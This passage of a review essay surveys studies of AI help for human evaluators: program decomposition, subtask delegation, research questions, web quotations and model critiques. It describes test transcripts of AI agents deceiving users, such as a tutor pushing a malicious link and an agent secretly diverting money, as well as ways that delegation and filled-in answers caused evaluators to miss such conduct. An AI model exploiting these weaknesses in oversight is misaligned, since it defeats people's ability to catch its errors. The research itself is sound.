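In an online Q&A in August 2022, Ought said that choosing a suitable task had been about as hard as choosing the right method. When an experiment failed, the researchers often couldn't tell whether the method was at fault or would have worked on a simpler task. Their findings "seemed brittle" and depended heavily on the task. By then Elicit had become a research assistant, and Ought was using language models for the small steps, such as checking whether a paragraph mentions a placebo. Ought later made Elicit a separate company and moved most of its staff there (Ought, 2023). The 2020 report had listed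 a closer comparison of depth 1 with deeper trees among the most interesting next steps, but Ought never published one.

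## Subtasks for people repairing programs and rating AI outputs

In Ought's experiments, people split the tasks themselves, which was slow and often went wrong. A language model can split a task in seconds. Three later studies had a model do this for people who then repaired a program or answered a question. One used the model only to rearrange a faulty program into labelled parts. The other two also had the model answer most of the subquestions it wrote.

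### Splitting programs so that people can repair them

In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used puzzles for which a program must give the right output on every test case. GPT-4 wrote a program for each puzzle, usually as one block of code. It then rewrote the program as three or four named functions, each with a short description of its subtask. The researchers accepted a rewritten program only if it gave the same outputs as the original on the test cases, so the rewriting shouldn't have repaired the program or added new faults. The person saw all the parts at once and could change any of them. This method lays out the whole output so that its parts are easier to check, rather than giving the person an isolated subquestion.

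There are many ways to split a program, and Wen and colleagues wanted the ones that help people most. They scored each version by having someone repair it and tracking the share of test cases that the program passed as the work went on. The score, which they call assistive value, is the area under that curve:

*η* = ∫₀ᵀ *s*(*t*) d*t*,

where *s*(*t*) is the share of test cases passed after *t* minutes and *T* is the length of the session. For example, suppose a program passes half its tests at the start of a 30-minute session. If someone repairs it completely at minute 10, the score is 0.5 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 25. If the repair comes at minute 25, the score is 17.5. A version therefore scores well if people can repair it at all and also if they can do so quickly.

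After each repair, the programmer wrote down how the split had helped or got in the way. One complaint was that the functions followed the syntax of the code and not the logical steps of the solution. The researchers then looked for pairs of versions with very different scores where the comments explained the difference. They needed only five pairs because they used them as examples in GPT-4's instructions instead of retraining it. They had GPT-4 criticise a first split, write several new versions in response to the criticism, and choose the best one.

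In the last step, GPT-4 picked the higher-scoring of two versions of a program 78.1% of the time with the examples and 66.7% without them. People who looked at the two versions without repairing them picked the better one 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. People apparently can't tell which way of splitting a program will help them until they have worked with it.

The researchers recruited 30 Python programmers, mostly college students, who worked for 177 hours in total. Eleven were experts, including six medallists from national or international programming olympiads. The other 19 could solve medium-level practice problems but rarely hard ones. The test used 30 problems that GPT-4's programs had failed to solve.

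With the learned splits, the share of programs that passed every test after repair rose from 30% to 63.3% for non-experts and from 56.7% to 90% for experts, a gain of ten problems out of 30 for each group. Non-experts also worked 3.3 times as fast, reaching an average of 68% of test cases passed in 12 minutes instead of 40. Experts worked 2.4 times as fast. Non-experts with the split programs did about as well as experts without them. The differences were statistically significant, and most of the benefit came on hard problems.

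The researchers also tried a mechanical rule that turned every loop and condition into its own function. This produced more functions than the learned method but helped people little. The learned splits worked partly by making omissions visible. One program had a separate function for each of two special cases, and the person repairing it quickly noticed that a third was missing. Another program, for a puzzle about doors that affect one another, had a function for changing a single door. The function's name made it obvious that the program wrongly treated each door independently. In both cases, the person had to see the parts together to find the fault.

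This is the strongest result for splitting tasks in any of the studies with people, but it measures how well people repair programs. The researchers had removed every program that already worked and told people to debug the rest, so nobody had to decide whether a program was wrong. People could also submit changes as often as they liked and see how many tests the program passed. An evaluator who must accept or reject an answer usually has no such tests. Wen and colleagues also note that they didn't specifically choose problems with subtle errors that people tend to overlook.

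They did test error detection with an AI as the judge. When GPT-4 had to say whether its own programs were correct, splitting the programs raised its accuracy from 10.2% to 42.9% on one collection of problems and from 26.7% to 62.5% on another. The gains are large, but most of GPT-4's programs for these problems were wrong, so its accuracy would also have risen if it had become more likely to call any program wrong. That explanation can't be ruled out from the overall accuracy figures.

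### People's own skill at splitting questions

If people can't tell which split of a program will help them, they may also struggle to split a task themselves. Su, Cardie and Healey (2025) tested this in *Multi-Hop Question Answering* with 40 online workers, excluding one whose answers made no sense. The questions needed facts from more than one passage. For example, to say where the 40th president of the United States was born, a person must first find out who that was.

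| Task | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a question that needs several facts | 80.2% | 97 seconds |
| Split such a question into simple ones | 78.2% | 20 seconds |
| Answer simple questions from the passages | 84.1% | 139 seconds |
| Combine simple answers supplied by the researchers | 97.3% | 9 seconds |
| Say whether a question needs one fact or several | 67.9% | 11 seconds |

People did worst at recognising that a question had several steps, even though they had just done four tasks with such questions and guessing would have been right half the time. They recognised only 65.3% of the questions that needed several facts. Someone who doesn't notice the steps has no reason to split the question. The volunteer with the lease faced this problem, because "may the tenant leave early?" sounds like a question that one clause could answer.

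They were better at splitting a question once they knew it was complex. The 78.2% may understate their skill, because the most common mistake was to leave out the last step, such as comparing two dates after finding them. A person would hardly need to be told to do that, though a computer program might.

Splitting wouldn't necessarily have improved their answers. Suppose a question needs two facts, and people find each one 84.1% of the time and combine them correctly 97.3% of the time. If the errors are independent, they will be right 0.841² × 0.973, or about 69%, of the time, which is below the 80.2% they scored by answering the whole question directly. Errors probably cluster on the harder questions, which would narrow the gap, and each task had only about six questions. But the calculation shows why each part needs to be much easier than the whole question for splitting to help.

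These results suggest dividing the work so that a model finds the steps and a person combines the answers. Su and colleagues recommend something similar, though they think people could also split a question into steps once an AI had pointed out that it was complex.

### Delegating the uncertain parts

In Xu and colleagues' method, subtask delegation, GPT-5-mini splits an item into subtasks, answers each one and rates its confidence in each answer. A person must answer any subtask where that confidence is below 80%, and may correct the model's other answers. GPT-5-mini then combines the answers into a final one. The method aims to use people's time only where the model's confidence is low.

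The researchers tried this on the 191 items where the model had the least confidence in its overall answer. Including some items from pilot rounds, each item had an average of 8.9 subtasks, of which 1.8 went to people. The researchers compared the method with people working alone and with people who saw the model's two most likely answers. They set some items aside to calibrate confidence, which left 122 for the comparison. The table shows the number of items on which the majority answer was right.

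| Kind of item | Items | People alone | With two suggested answers | With subtasks | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts to look up online | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| Questions about long stories | 16 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 13 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Very hard specialist questions | 11 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Deception by an AI assistant | 17 | 9 | 13 | 0 | 14 |
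| All | 122 | 43 | 47 | 36 | 46 |

Overall, 29.5% of answers were right with subtasks, compared with 35.2% for people alone. Xu and colleagues highlight gains of 10 points on facts, 25 on stories and 18 on specialist questions, but these amount to only two, four and two more correct answers, and samples this small can't show which kinds of task the method suits.

The gain on stories probably had little to do with people. GPT-5-mini was so confident on these items that it passed only 0.5% of the subtasks to people, and the final score was the same as the model's own score. The researchers suggest that the subtasks directed people to the relevant passages. But since the model answered nearly all the subtasks and wrote the final answer, the gain may have come from the model alone.

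The factual questions are better evidence for the method. People received almost half the subtasks, and the combined answers beat both people alone and the AI alone. Answering each question requires linking several facts, for example to find which politician took up a post in the year when two other events happened. A person can look up each fact without knowing the rest of the question, so splitting the question loses little.

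Other tasks were harder to divide into useful subtasks. For some logic puzzles, GPT-5-mini translated each character's statement into formal logic with complete confidence but wrote no subtask for solving the puzzle. On some science questions, it was at least 90% confident in every subtask, sent none of them to a person, and still reached the wrong answer. This is a basic weakness of sending people only the uncertain parts. The method works when a model has low confidence in the parts it might get wrong, but the errors that most need an outside check are the ones it makes with high confidence.

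### How the question about deception disappeared

Delegation did worst on the deception task, in which people read a transcript and judged whether the AI assistant in it was behaving suspiciously. Xu and colleagues describe the effect in their introduction as a gain of zero points, but their results show that accuracy fell to zero. All 17 final answers were wrong, including those for nine transcripts that people had judged correctly on their own.

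In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini split the review of this transcript into ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away. In another transcript, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. GPT-5-mini split this review into 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks, and answered all of them itself with high confidence. Neither list included a subtask about whether the assistant was doing anything suspicious.

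In a third kind of transcript, an assistant defended a false claim. The subtasks did check the claim, but the two given to people were about sources and other possible motives, not whether the assistant was being deceptive.

Splitting the topic of a conversation is easier than splitting the question about it, and whoever answers the parts may never learn what the question was. But random guesses on a yes-or-no question would have been right for about half the transcripts, so a score of zero suggests that the final step often wasn't answering that question. The result is probably better evidence about this set of instructions than about decomposition in general. The researchers propose telling the model to write subtasks about the assistant's conduct, or showing people the whole conversation with the suspicious passages marked.

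The researchers also conclude that delegation causes less over-reliance than showing people two suggested answers. With subtasks, individual accuracy fell from 43.5% to 35.8% where the AI was right and rose from 19.3% to 20.5% where it was wrong. Neither change was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that delegation protects against over-reliance. The researchers attribute the effect to people working without seeing the model's answers, but they also describe an interface that displays the AI's answer with each subtask. Because GPT-5-mini wrote the final answer, these figures measure the accuracy of the combined system, not of what people themselves believed.

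### The comparison on 3,957 items

Several of the same researchers ran a much larger comparison later in 2026. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. The items included factual questions, transcripts of possible deception, pairs of replies from which a user had chosen one, and tasks that a household robot should either carry out or refuse. At least three people judged each item in each condition, and the researchers used the most common answer.

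One group saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short reason. The answers appeared in random order and without the model's confidence, to make people less likely to defer to its top choice. Another group worked through subtasks from Gemini 3 Flash, which had to consider the overall objective and explain how each subtask was relevant. This should prevent lists like the one about gardening. To measure the model's confidence in a subtask, the researchers had it answer several times and counted how often its answers agreed. The form already contained the model's confident answers. People could edit these, filled in the rest, and made the final decision.

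| | Unaided | Candidate answers from Sonnet | Subtasks from Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Correction rate on Sonnet's errors | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Correction rate on Gemini's errors | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

Accuracy rose by two points with subtasks, but people corrected far fewer of Gemini's errors. Gemini got about 63% of the items right and roughly 1,450 wrong. People working alone correctly answered about 520 of the items it got wrong, while people with subtasks correctly answered about 315. On the items Gemini got right, accuracy rose by 11.5 points with subtasks, which more than offset this loss.

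The subtasks' net effect on accuracy depends on how often the model is right, as in the invented example at the start. If these changes stayed the same, the subtasks would lower accuracy wherever the model was right on less than about 56% of the items.

On the 3,163 items that Shi and colleagues kept for testing, people with subtasks scored 66.5% and Gemini alone scored 64.9%, so people added a little. On two collections of items, people with subtasks scored exactly the same as Gemini. With subtasks, their accuracy rose from 37.9% to 72.4% on questions about when law or medicine calls for treating groups of people differently, and from about 61% to 71.7% on questions about suspicious behaviour by AI agents. Equal scores are what one would expect if people mostly accepted what the model had written, though they don't prove that the answers were identical.

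The results on the second of those collections also show that delegation does not always fail on deception. The transcripts came from SHADE-Arena, one of the sources on which the earlier version had scored zero, and keeping the objective in view may have helped. On the robot tasks, however, people became less accurate on detailed unsafe plans, where accuracy matters most for safety. Their accuracy on these plans fell from 89.7% to 84.9% with subtasks and to 81.2% with candidate answers, while their accuracy on safe plans rose.

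### Answers already filled in

The subtasks were meant to focus people's effort on what the model didn't know, but they often left people little to do. On the questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini had filled in 96% of the subtasks, and 86.5% of the sessions had no blanks. People mostly reviewed the model's answers, much as they would have if the model had just given its opinion.

Shi and colleagues describe a case where a user worried that writing for streaming services had changed the art. The first reply addressed this worry and ended with a question, while the second began with generic reassurance. The user preferred the first, as did all three people who judged the pair without help. With subtasks, all three chose the second. On the form, the model had already answered that the second reply offered more empathetic and detailed validation, and it had also answered which reply was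 better overall. One subtask included a note that both replies shared the same template text in the middle and at the end, which might have counted against the second reply, but the verdict did not reflect this.

The form made the analysis look more careful than it was, because the same model filled in all three boxes. Their agreement is much weaker evidence for the conclusion than agreement among three separate reviewers would have been, especially if one of the boxes already contains the verdict.

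Missing context can also make the answers in the boxes misleading. In another pair of replies, one ended by asking whether the effects of music resembled those in "the movie you watched". Gemini had filled in that the user never mentioned a movie, so the reference was irrelevant. All three people then rejected this reply, although the user had preferred it and all three unaided judges had chosen it. But the researchers had left out the earlier part of the conversation, where the movie may well have come up. Gemini's answer was correct for the text on the screen but may have led people to the wrong conclusion, so Shi and colleagues don't count this as a clear error of reasoning.

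Subtasks could mislead people even when the model's own answer was correct. One question asked for a Danish film director born a given number of years after an unnamed singer and an unnamed producer. Gemini correctly answered Nicolas Winding Refn, but the form showed only subtasks. Each of the three people started from a different producer that the model had filled in, and each reached a different wrong director. One person had seen Refn's name in the first round, as a suggestion with 60% confidence, but dropped it in the second.

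Showing people several candidate answers didn't stop them from deferring to the model either. In some cases, Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another of its candidates was right. Among people who picked one of the candidates in these cases, only 11% chose the right one on a test of deceptive messages, and only 16% did on the pairs of replies. The list didn't show which candidate was Sonnet's top answer, so Sonnet's written reasons may have been enough to persuade them.

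### Why the comparison isn't causal

The large fall in the correction rate isn't an experimental estimate of the effect of subtasks. Shi and colleagues collected data for each condition in a separate online study between late July and late August 2026, and their records don't show that they assigned people to conditions at random. The groups may therefore have differed in skill or motivation. Eleven people judged all the robot tasks without help, making about 175 judgements each, while 43 people shared the same tasks in the subtask condition and made about 45 each. Practice or boredom could therefore account for part of any difference.

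The two kinds of help, candidate answers and subtasks, also came from different models, Sonnet and Gemini, because the researchers couldn't afford to test both methods with both models. Any difference in results could therefore be due to the models rather than the methods. The correction rates also don't refer to the exact answers people saw, because the researchers scored each model in a separate run. For factual and cultural questions, the models could search the web in that run but not while helping people.

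On the cultural questions, most of the apparent advantage of subtasks at first came from how the researchers' software processed the answers. It rejected 25.8% of the unaided answers because people had typed them in an unexpected format, but only 0.08% of those from the subtask form. The researchers later corrected this.

Still, a difference in skill probably does not explain the main pattern, which is that people did better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong, with both methods and both models. Less able people would probably have done worse in both cases. Averaged over the eight collections, individual accuracy with subtasks was 17.5 points higher on items that Gemini got right and 10.8 points lower on items it got wrong. People who adopt many of a model's answers would produce this pattern, and the session records contain examples of people doing so.

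### Why repair went better than error-catching

Wen and colleagues found large gains from splitting the work into subtasks. People in the other two studies gained little overall, and in the larger one they caught fewer errors. Different tasks and models may explain some of this, but differences in the help people received probably mattered too.

The programmers already knew that something was wrong. Someone who is sure that a program contains a fault will keep looking until they find it, and dividing the program into smaller parts shortens the search. A rater doesn't know whether the answer contains an error, so dividing the task may reassure them. If they find nothing wrong in eight subtasks, they have a reason to stop and accept the answer.

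The test cases also protected programmers from false confidence. If they misunderstood a function, their repair failed and they tried again. The raters got no comparable signal. Looking up a fact online comes closest, which may help explain why delegation in Xu and colleagues' study did best on questions where people could do that.

Finally, the split programs contained only the code under review, rearranged into functions, and a description of what each function was meant to do. They gave people no verdict to defer to, and GPT-4 could provide this help without knowing where the fault was. Most of the subtasks in the other studies came with the model's answers, so a model that was wrong about the whole question could repeat its mistake in the parts. The programming method also learned from records of what had sped people up, whereas the other two relied on instructions that researchers had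 written.

No study varied these explanations one at a time, so they are hard to separate. A study could give programmers a mixture of correct and faulty programs, without tests, and ask them which to accept. If splitting still helped, knowing about the fault in advance couldn't be the main reason for the gains. Another study could randomly assign raters to the same subtasks with the boxes either blank or filled in. Raters with blank boxes would have nothing to copy, but filling them in would take up much of the time that delegation is meant to save. Su and colleagues' participants had to find the simple answers themselves, which took them longer than answering the full question directly.

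## Prepared questions and search results for fact-checkers

In the delegation studies, a model wrote the subquestions and then answered most of them itself. In the second study of their 2025 paper, Recchia and colleagues had people answer the questions by researching them online. Jain and colleagues had a model do the research and varied how much of its findings and opinions the human raters saw. In both studies, people received the help as finished text and couldn't talk to the helper.

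### Six questions to research

Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom who had already completed a shorter version of the task. Over several weeks, each freelancer answered 48 two-choice questions, 12 each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban. Participants first estimated how likely each option was to be right, then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning and gave a new estimate. They gave a final estimate after about 20 minutes of online research without AI. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions (75%), but participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

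GPT-4 argued for the answer it chose, so this was open consultancy, the baseline missing from the debate experiments with human judges. Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw six research questions, also written by GPT-4, below each answer. The researchers had told GPT-4 that the answer might be wrong, and had asked for questions that people could look up online and that would help them decide between the two options. They had also asked it to indicate how important each question was.

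One item asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options were identical except that A had the word *klaku* where B had *krixa*. GPT-4 chose A, explaining that *klaku* means to cry and *krixa* means to scream. In short, it suggested these questions:

| Priority | Question | Can the answer separate A from B? |
|---|---|---|
| High | What does *klaku* mean? | Yes |
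| High | What does *krixa* mean? | Yes |
| Medium | Do the opening words mean "At the funeral, I"? | No, both options contain them |
| Medium | Does the surrounding construction mean "can only"? | No, both options contain it |
| Low | Is there a more accurate translation than either option? | No |
| Low | Do any nuances or idioms affect the translation? | Possibly |

The first two questions directly address the difference between the options. In one transcribed screen recording, a person who apparently worked without AI help searched for both words together and found a dictionary that defines *krixa* as crying out, yelling or howling. The next three questions can't distinguish A from B, although the researchers had asked for questions that could. Someone who divided the 20 minutes equally among all six questions would spend ten on these three. They would probably also find that GPT-4 had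 translated the shared words correctly, which could make its answer seem better supported without helping them choose.

### No gain from the list

Participants with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Judging by the experiment's size and the reported spread of scores, the true effect is probably between a loss of three percentage points and a gain of one.

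The researchers paid $17.50 per question, or $840 for all 48. At 20 minutes per question, the participants did about 1,700 hours of research in total. On average, they still scored slightly below the 75% they would have got by accepting every answer from GPT-4.

In the first of two waves, accuracy among the 67 people was 72% with the list and 74% without it, a significant difference. In the second wave, accuracy among the 39 people was 75% with the list and 74% without it.

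Between the waves, the researchers added a $15 bonus for each correct answer on 45 of the questions and let people stop early if more research seemed pointless. In the first wave, anyone who finished early had to spend the remaining minutes checking claims in GPT-4's answer.

A change in when the timer started may have mattered more. In the first wave, participants started their 20-minute timer before opening the question, so reading the list used up research time. In the second, they started it after reading everything. This could explain why the list lowered accuracy only in the first wave, but the second wave was small and the researchers changed several things at once.

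The group without the list also did better in a planned analysis of people's probability estimates. Between their first and final estimates, the odds they assigned to the right answer rose about 3.2-fold, compared with about 2.7-fold for people with the list. This difference emerged during the online research, not when people first read the questions.

Another ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer or list. They were right 73% of the time, about the same as both main groups, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while another two scored 50% and 58.3%. The researchers didn't assign these ten people at random, and with so few people the average has a margin of error of about nine points either way.

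The standard deviation was 12 points among these ten, four among people who saw only GPT-4's answer, and six among those who also had the list. People who rely on the same adviser tend to make the same mistakes, so we would expect the narrow spread in the main groups if participants mostly deferred to GPT-4.

### Growing confidence in wrong answers

Reading GPT-4's answer made participants more confident in it, and researching the question increased their confidence further. Their confidence rose even when the answer was wrong, though by less. The bonus in the second wave did not prevent this.

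Participants' written explanations in Recchia and colleagues' 2026 version suggest a reason. Many became more confident because they had found nothing that contradicted GPT-4. One participant, who was assessing a wrong answer, had researched every question on the list and wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". This participant thought a probability of 100% would have been justified.

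How much a fruitless search should reassure someone depends on how likely it was to expose an error. Suppose a person starts with confidence *p* in the answer. If the answer is wrong, their research will contradict it with probability *c*, and if it is right, their research will never contradict it. After finding no contradiction, their confidence should be

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)).

If a person thinks an answer is 75% likely to be right, and a search that would expose 80% of wrong answers finds no error, their confidence should rise to 94%. If the search would expose only 20% of wrong answers, it should rise to 79%. Even a careful person will therefore become somewhat more confident in some wrong answers. People make a mistake when they find a few pages that agree with the model and treat this as a thorough check.

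Recchia and colleagues attribute the pattern to confirmation bias. Some of the written explanations fit this, but others look more like deference. One participant didn't understand a legal question well enough to decide and sided with GPT-4 because it was usually right. The experiment can't measure how much of the rise in confidence was unjustified, because the researchers didn't randomly assign anyone to do the research before seeing GPT-4's answer. They also caution that the effect might be weaker with expert judges or easier questions.

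The list was supposed to make people more doubtful of wrong answers, but an exploratory analysis found no sign of this. People with the list moved towards GPT-4's answer as much as people without it when the answer was wrong, and less when it was right.

### Why the questions didn't help

The researchers asked subject experts to assess the lists for the 12 questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly. The experts thought 28 of the 72 suggested questions (39%) would probably lead a non-expert in a helpful direction. The share was 10 of 18 for surgery and 4 of 18 for Lojban.

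GPT-4's priority ratings were somewhat informative. The experts, who couldn't see the ratings, approved 22 of the 43 questions that GPT-4 had marked high priority and only six of the other 29. But GPT-4 marked well over half of the questions high priority, so participants still had many to choose from.

The poor quality of many questions probably explains part of the result, but not all of it. Each of the 12 lists contained at least one question that the expert considered useful, so participants had a promising lead every time GPT-4 was wrong. They may have ignored it, run out of time or failed to understand what they found. Six questions in 20 minutes leaves little more than three minutes for each, and according to the 2026 version, many would have taken much longer.

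Recchia and colleagues also suggest that the list gave people too much to think about, so some worked through it mechanically instead of assessing the answer. Participants' written explanations give this some support. One described researching each question to see whether the results agreed with the AI, and concluded that they did.

The difficulty of the subjects is a weaker explanation for the list's failure, because both groups faced the same questions. It may explain why even a good question didn't help people who couldn't interpret the answer. But two of the ten people without AI help got almost 90% right, so research could sometimes overcome this difficulty.

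The researchers also tried automating the check. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, broke the question and its own answer into subquestions with one-sentence answers. Software checked these answers through web searches, and Claude used the results to reach a verdict. This did no better than asking a model the original question directly, so people's limited time and patience may not be the only reason subquestions failed to help on this material.

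### Evidence with and without a verdict

Jain and colleagues' raters had the simpler task of checking single sentences from Google's Gemini chatbot. The assistant, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into separate claims and searched the web for evidence on each claim. It then selected word-for-word quotations from the search results, explained what they implied, and judged each claim and the sentence as a whole.

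In an example report on strawberries, the assistant separates the claim that they contain vitamin C from the claim that they provide a significant share of a person's daily needs. It judges the second claim accurate because adults need 40 mg a day and 100 g of strawberries contain 58.8 mg. But another passage it quotes gives a range of 5 to 50 mg per 100 g for fresh strawberries. The explanation doesn't mention this range, so only readers who check the quotations will notice how widely the figure varies.

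Before the results were available, Bridgers (2024) explained in *Scalable Oversight* that the researchers compared different parts of such reports because they wanted raters neither to ignore the assistant nor to depend on it too much. Shah and colleagues warned that raters who receive an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it.

The main comparison covers 280 of the collection's 1,918 sentences, those on which the assistant was least confident. The researchers measured confidence by running the assistant up to 50 times on each sentence and counting how often it reached the same verdict. On these sentences, the assistant was right about 60% of the time, compared with 67.3% for people working without it. It is unusual for an evaluator's helper to be less accurate than the evaluator, but such a helper may still find useful evidence.

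One group of online workers had no help, and nine others saw different versions of the assistant's report. The groups averaged about 72 people, and nobody took part in more than one. Everyone could search the web themselves. The table shows the accuracy of individual raters in five of the ten groups.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Assistant's verdict right | Assistant's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
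| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, explanations and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two full reports with opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

The 45% figure is calculated from the others in its row. Raters who saw the assistant's explanations and verdicts did best where it was right, but they corrected its errors less often, by about 16 points. Showing them the assistant's confidence as well did not prevent this harm. Raters who saw only its overall verdict and confidence, with no evidence, also did significantly worse than unaided raters where it was wrong. For raters who saw the verdict alone, the drop was not quite statistically significant.

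Quotations without a verdict helped raters when the assistant was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Even when its verdict was wrong, the assistant may have found the right page and misunderstood it, in which case a rater could still reach the right conclusion from the quotation.

Search results alone did not produce the same benefit, although raters in that group spent the most time per sentence. The assistant therefore seems to have helped partly by selecting the relevant passages. Raters given opposing reports also avoided over-reliance, but the reports didn't help them where one of the verdicts was right. Jain and colleagues hadn't trained the assistant to argue both sides, and these raters had twice as much text to read as any other group, so they may have ignored much of it.

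The evidence that full reports cause over-reliance is stronger than the evidence that quotations improve accuracy. When the assistant was wrong, full reports made raters much less accurate (p < 0.001). Quotations raised overall accuracy by six points (p = 0.023), the only significant gain among nine comparisons with unaided raters. Raters who saw quotations were not significantly more accurate overall than those who saw the full report.

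The researchers also tested whether raters would be more careful if offered a bonus that doubled their hourly pay for getting at least 80% of their answers right. When the assistant was wrong, raters who saw the full report still did much worse than unaided raters. With the bonus, raters who saw quotations no longer did significantly better than unaided raters (72.4% compared with 68.9%).

### What changed with practice

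Jain and colleagues then used the quotations in a combined system. The assistant judged the sentences it was confident about, and several people voted on the other 280. The system was 91.3% accurate on the whole collection, compared with 89.3% when the voters had no help and 87.7% for the assistant alone.

But the votes with quotations came from a later round that was open to people who had taken part before, so practice may have contributed to the two-point gain. In another round, with similarly experienced raters, the combined system scored 90.5% with quotations and 90.3% without them. Using people for the difficult sentences still improved on the assistant alone.

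On the 280 difficult sentences, unaided accuracy had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%. The full report with confidence lowered it to 70.0%, a significant drop. Experienced raters may have learned to find the evidence themselves, so that the assistant mainly added its opinion. An organisation that tests an aid on new raters may therefore need to test it again once they are experienced.

### The question, the answer and the verdict

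Prepared questions may still be useful despite Recchia and colleagues' result, because the list group's questions were often poor and the group had already read a case for one answer. A useful question is one whose answer would probably be different if the model were wrong. Asking what *klaku* means or whether the flat in the lease example is a reduced-rent unit passes this test, but asking whether the shared part of two translations is correct does not. A longer list may therefore lower accuracy if the extra questions mainly produce reassuring answers.

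Jain and colleagues' result also doesn't fully answer whether to hide the verdict. Their raters always saw the sentence they had to judge, and the researchers hid only the assistant's opinion of it. In the other study, GPT-4's answer was the output being evaluated. An evaluator has to read that answer eventually, but could first research the question and record a conclusion.

The figures from the small group without AI help give a rough idea of what this could achieve. If a person is right 73% of the time, the model is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will agree on about 62% of two-choice questions and be right on about 89% of those. The other 38% could go to an expert. People and models probably find many of the same questions hard, which would make their agreement less reliable. Reading the model's answer first may also make a person's judgment much less independent,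 so disagreements that could have revealed an error may never appear.

Hiding the answer may not always be enough. Recchia and colleagues point out that evaluators may already know or guess what a model would claim, for example when judging whether it is truthful about its own aims. They might then trust the expected answer before receiving any help.

How much of each subquestion the helper answers also matters. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, the model often filled in its own conclusions, which people could simply accept. Recchia and colleagues' participants had to find and interpret everything themselves, and often lacked the time or knowledge to do so. A quotation is a middle option, because the helper finds the passage and the evaluator decides what it means.

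A quotation can still mislead if the helper leaves out the passages that contradict it. Jain and colleagues' assistant made mistakes but wasn't told to deceive, so their experiment doesn't show how quotations would work with a dishonest helper. The debate experiments suggest that selective quotation could be a serious problem, since consultants often won by withholding contrary evidence. Unlike the judges in those experiments, raters with web access can look for the missing passages themselves.

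## Written critiques of a model's answer

In a written critique, the helper points to particular flaws in an answer and explains them, whereas a quotation leaves the evaluator to work out what is wrong. The evaluator reads the comments next to the whole answer and decides which are right, but can't ask for more. For the tenant's lease, the helper could write a good two-sentence critique explaining that Schedule C withdraws the right to leave early for reduced-rent units and that the first page lists this flat as one. Because the helper has read the entire lease, nobody has to think of the right question in advance. But the helper also chooses what to mention, and could fill a page with fair points about email and deposits while leaving out Schedule C.

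Written critiques rely on flaws being easier to confirm than to find. Debate relies on this too, but it also lets the other side reply.

### Misleading summaries

William Saunders, who had worked on Ought's film-review experiment, later tested AI critiques at OpenAI. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained a language model on human-written critiques. The model criticised summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. In one example, a summary set a story about "King Steve" in a medieval kingdom, and the critique corrected the setting to a video game.

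The researchers asked people to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model and could adopt any of them with a click. The model wrote each critique without access to the others, so in this respect the critiques resembled answers to isolated subquestions.

People listed about 50% more flaws when they had the model's critiques. They adopted roughly as many critiques as the number of flaws unaided people found, and wrote about half that number themselves, perhaps because the model had already made some of the same points. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but people also found more of the serious ones.

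A longer list could just mean that people had become fussier. To check, the researchers had some people write summaries with a serious, hard-to-spot flaw and record what it was. Other people found this flaw 27% of the time without the model's critiques and 45% of the time with them, so they still missed it more than half the time with help. This is better evidence that critiques help than the longer lists are.

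The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged whether other people's criticisms were valid. They accepted 71% of criticisms from people with help and 73% from people without. The share of false criticisms was nearly the same, but people with help made more criticisms in total. The figures imply about 0.39 false criticisms per summary with help and 0.23 without, and about 0.96 valid ones with help and 0.62 without.

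The critiques did not noticeably slow people down. In an earlier trial, people took about 6.3 minutes per summary whether they had eight critiques or none. But the task was fairly easy, and Saunders and colleagues warn that the result might not hold for harder tasks.

### Flaws that a model detects but does not state

A critic can help only with flaws it describes. The researchers also trained their model to estimate whether a summary contained any flaw, without naming it, which let them compare what the model could detect with what it could explain.

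The researchers had the model write two summaries and chose between them in two ways. In the first, they took the summary that the model rated less likely to be flawed. In the second, the model criticised both summaries, people rated how serious each criticism was, and the researchers took the summary with the less serious criticism. If the first method picks better summaries, the model has detected problems that its critiques leave out.

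For summaries, the first method did better, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. In another test, the model's yes-or-no estimate also distinguished honest summaries from misleading ones better than a score based on its most useful critique, no matter how many critiques it wrote.

This doesn't prove that the model left out flaws it could have explained. It may, for example, have recognised the style of a careless writer without identifying any mistake. On addition and reading-comprehension questions, the critiques did better than the yes-or-no estimates, but in those tests a program checked whether each critique was valid, which gave them an advantage.

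### Training a critic on planted bugs

Two years later, another OpenAI team trained a critic called CriticGPT, based on GPT-4, to review computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) first paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors also ran an existing critic on the program three times and were supposed to keep only bugs that the critic missed at least once.

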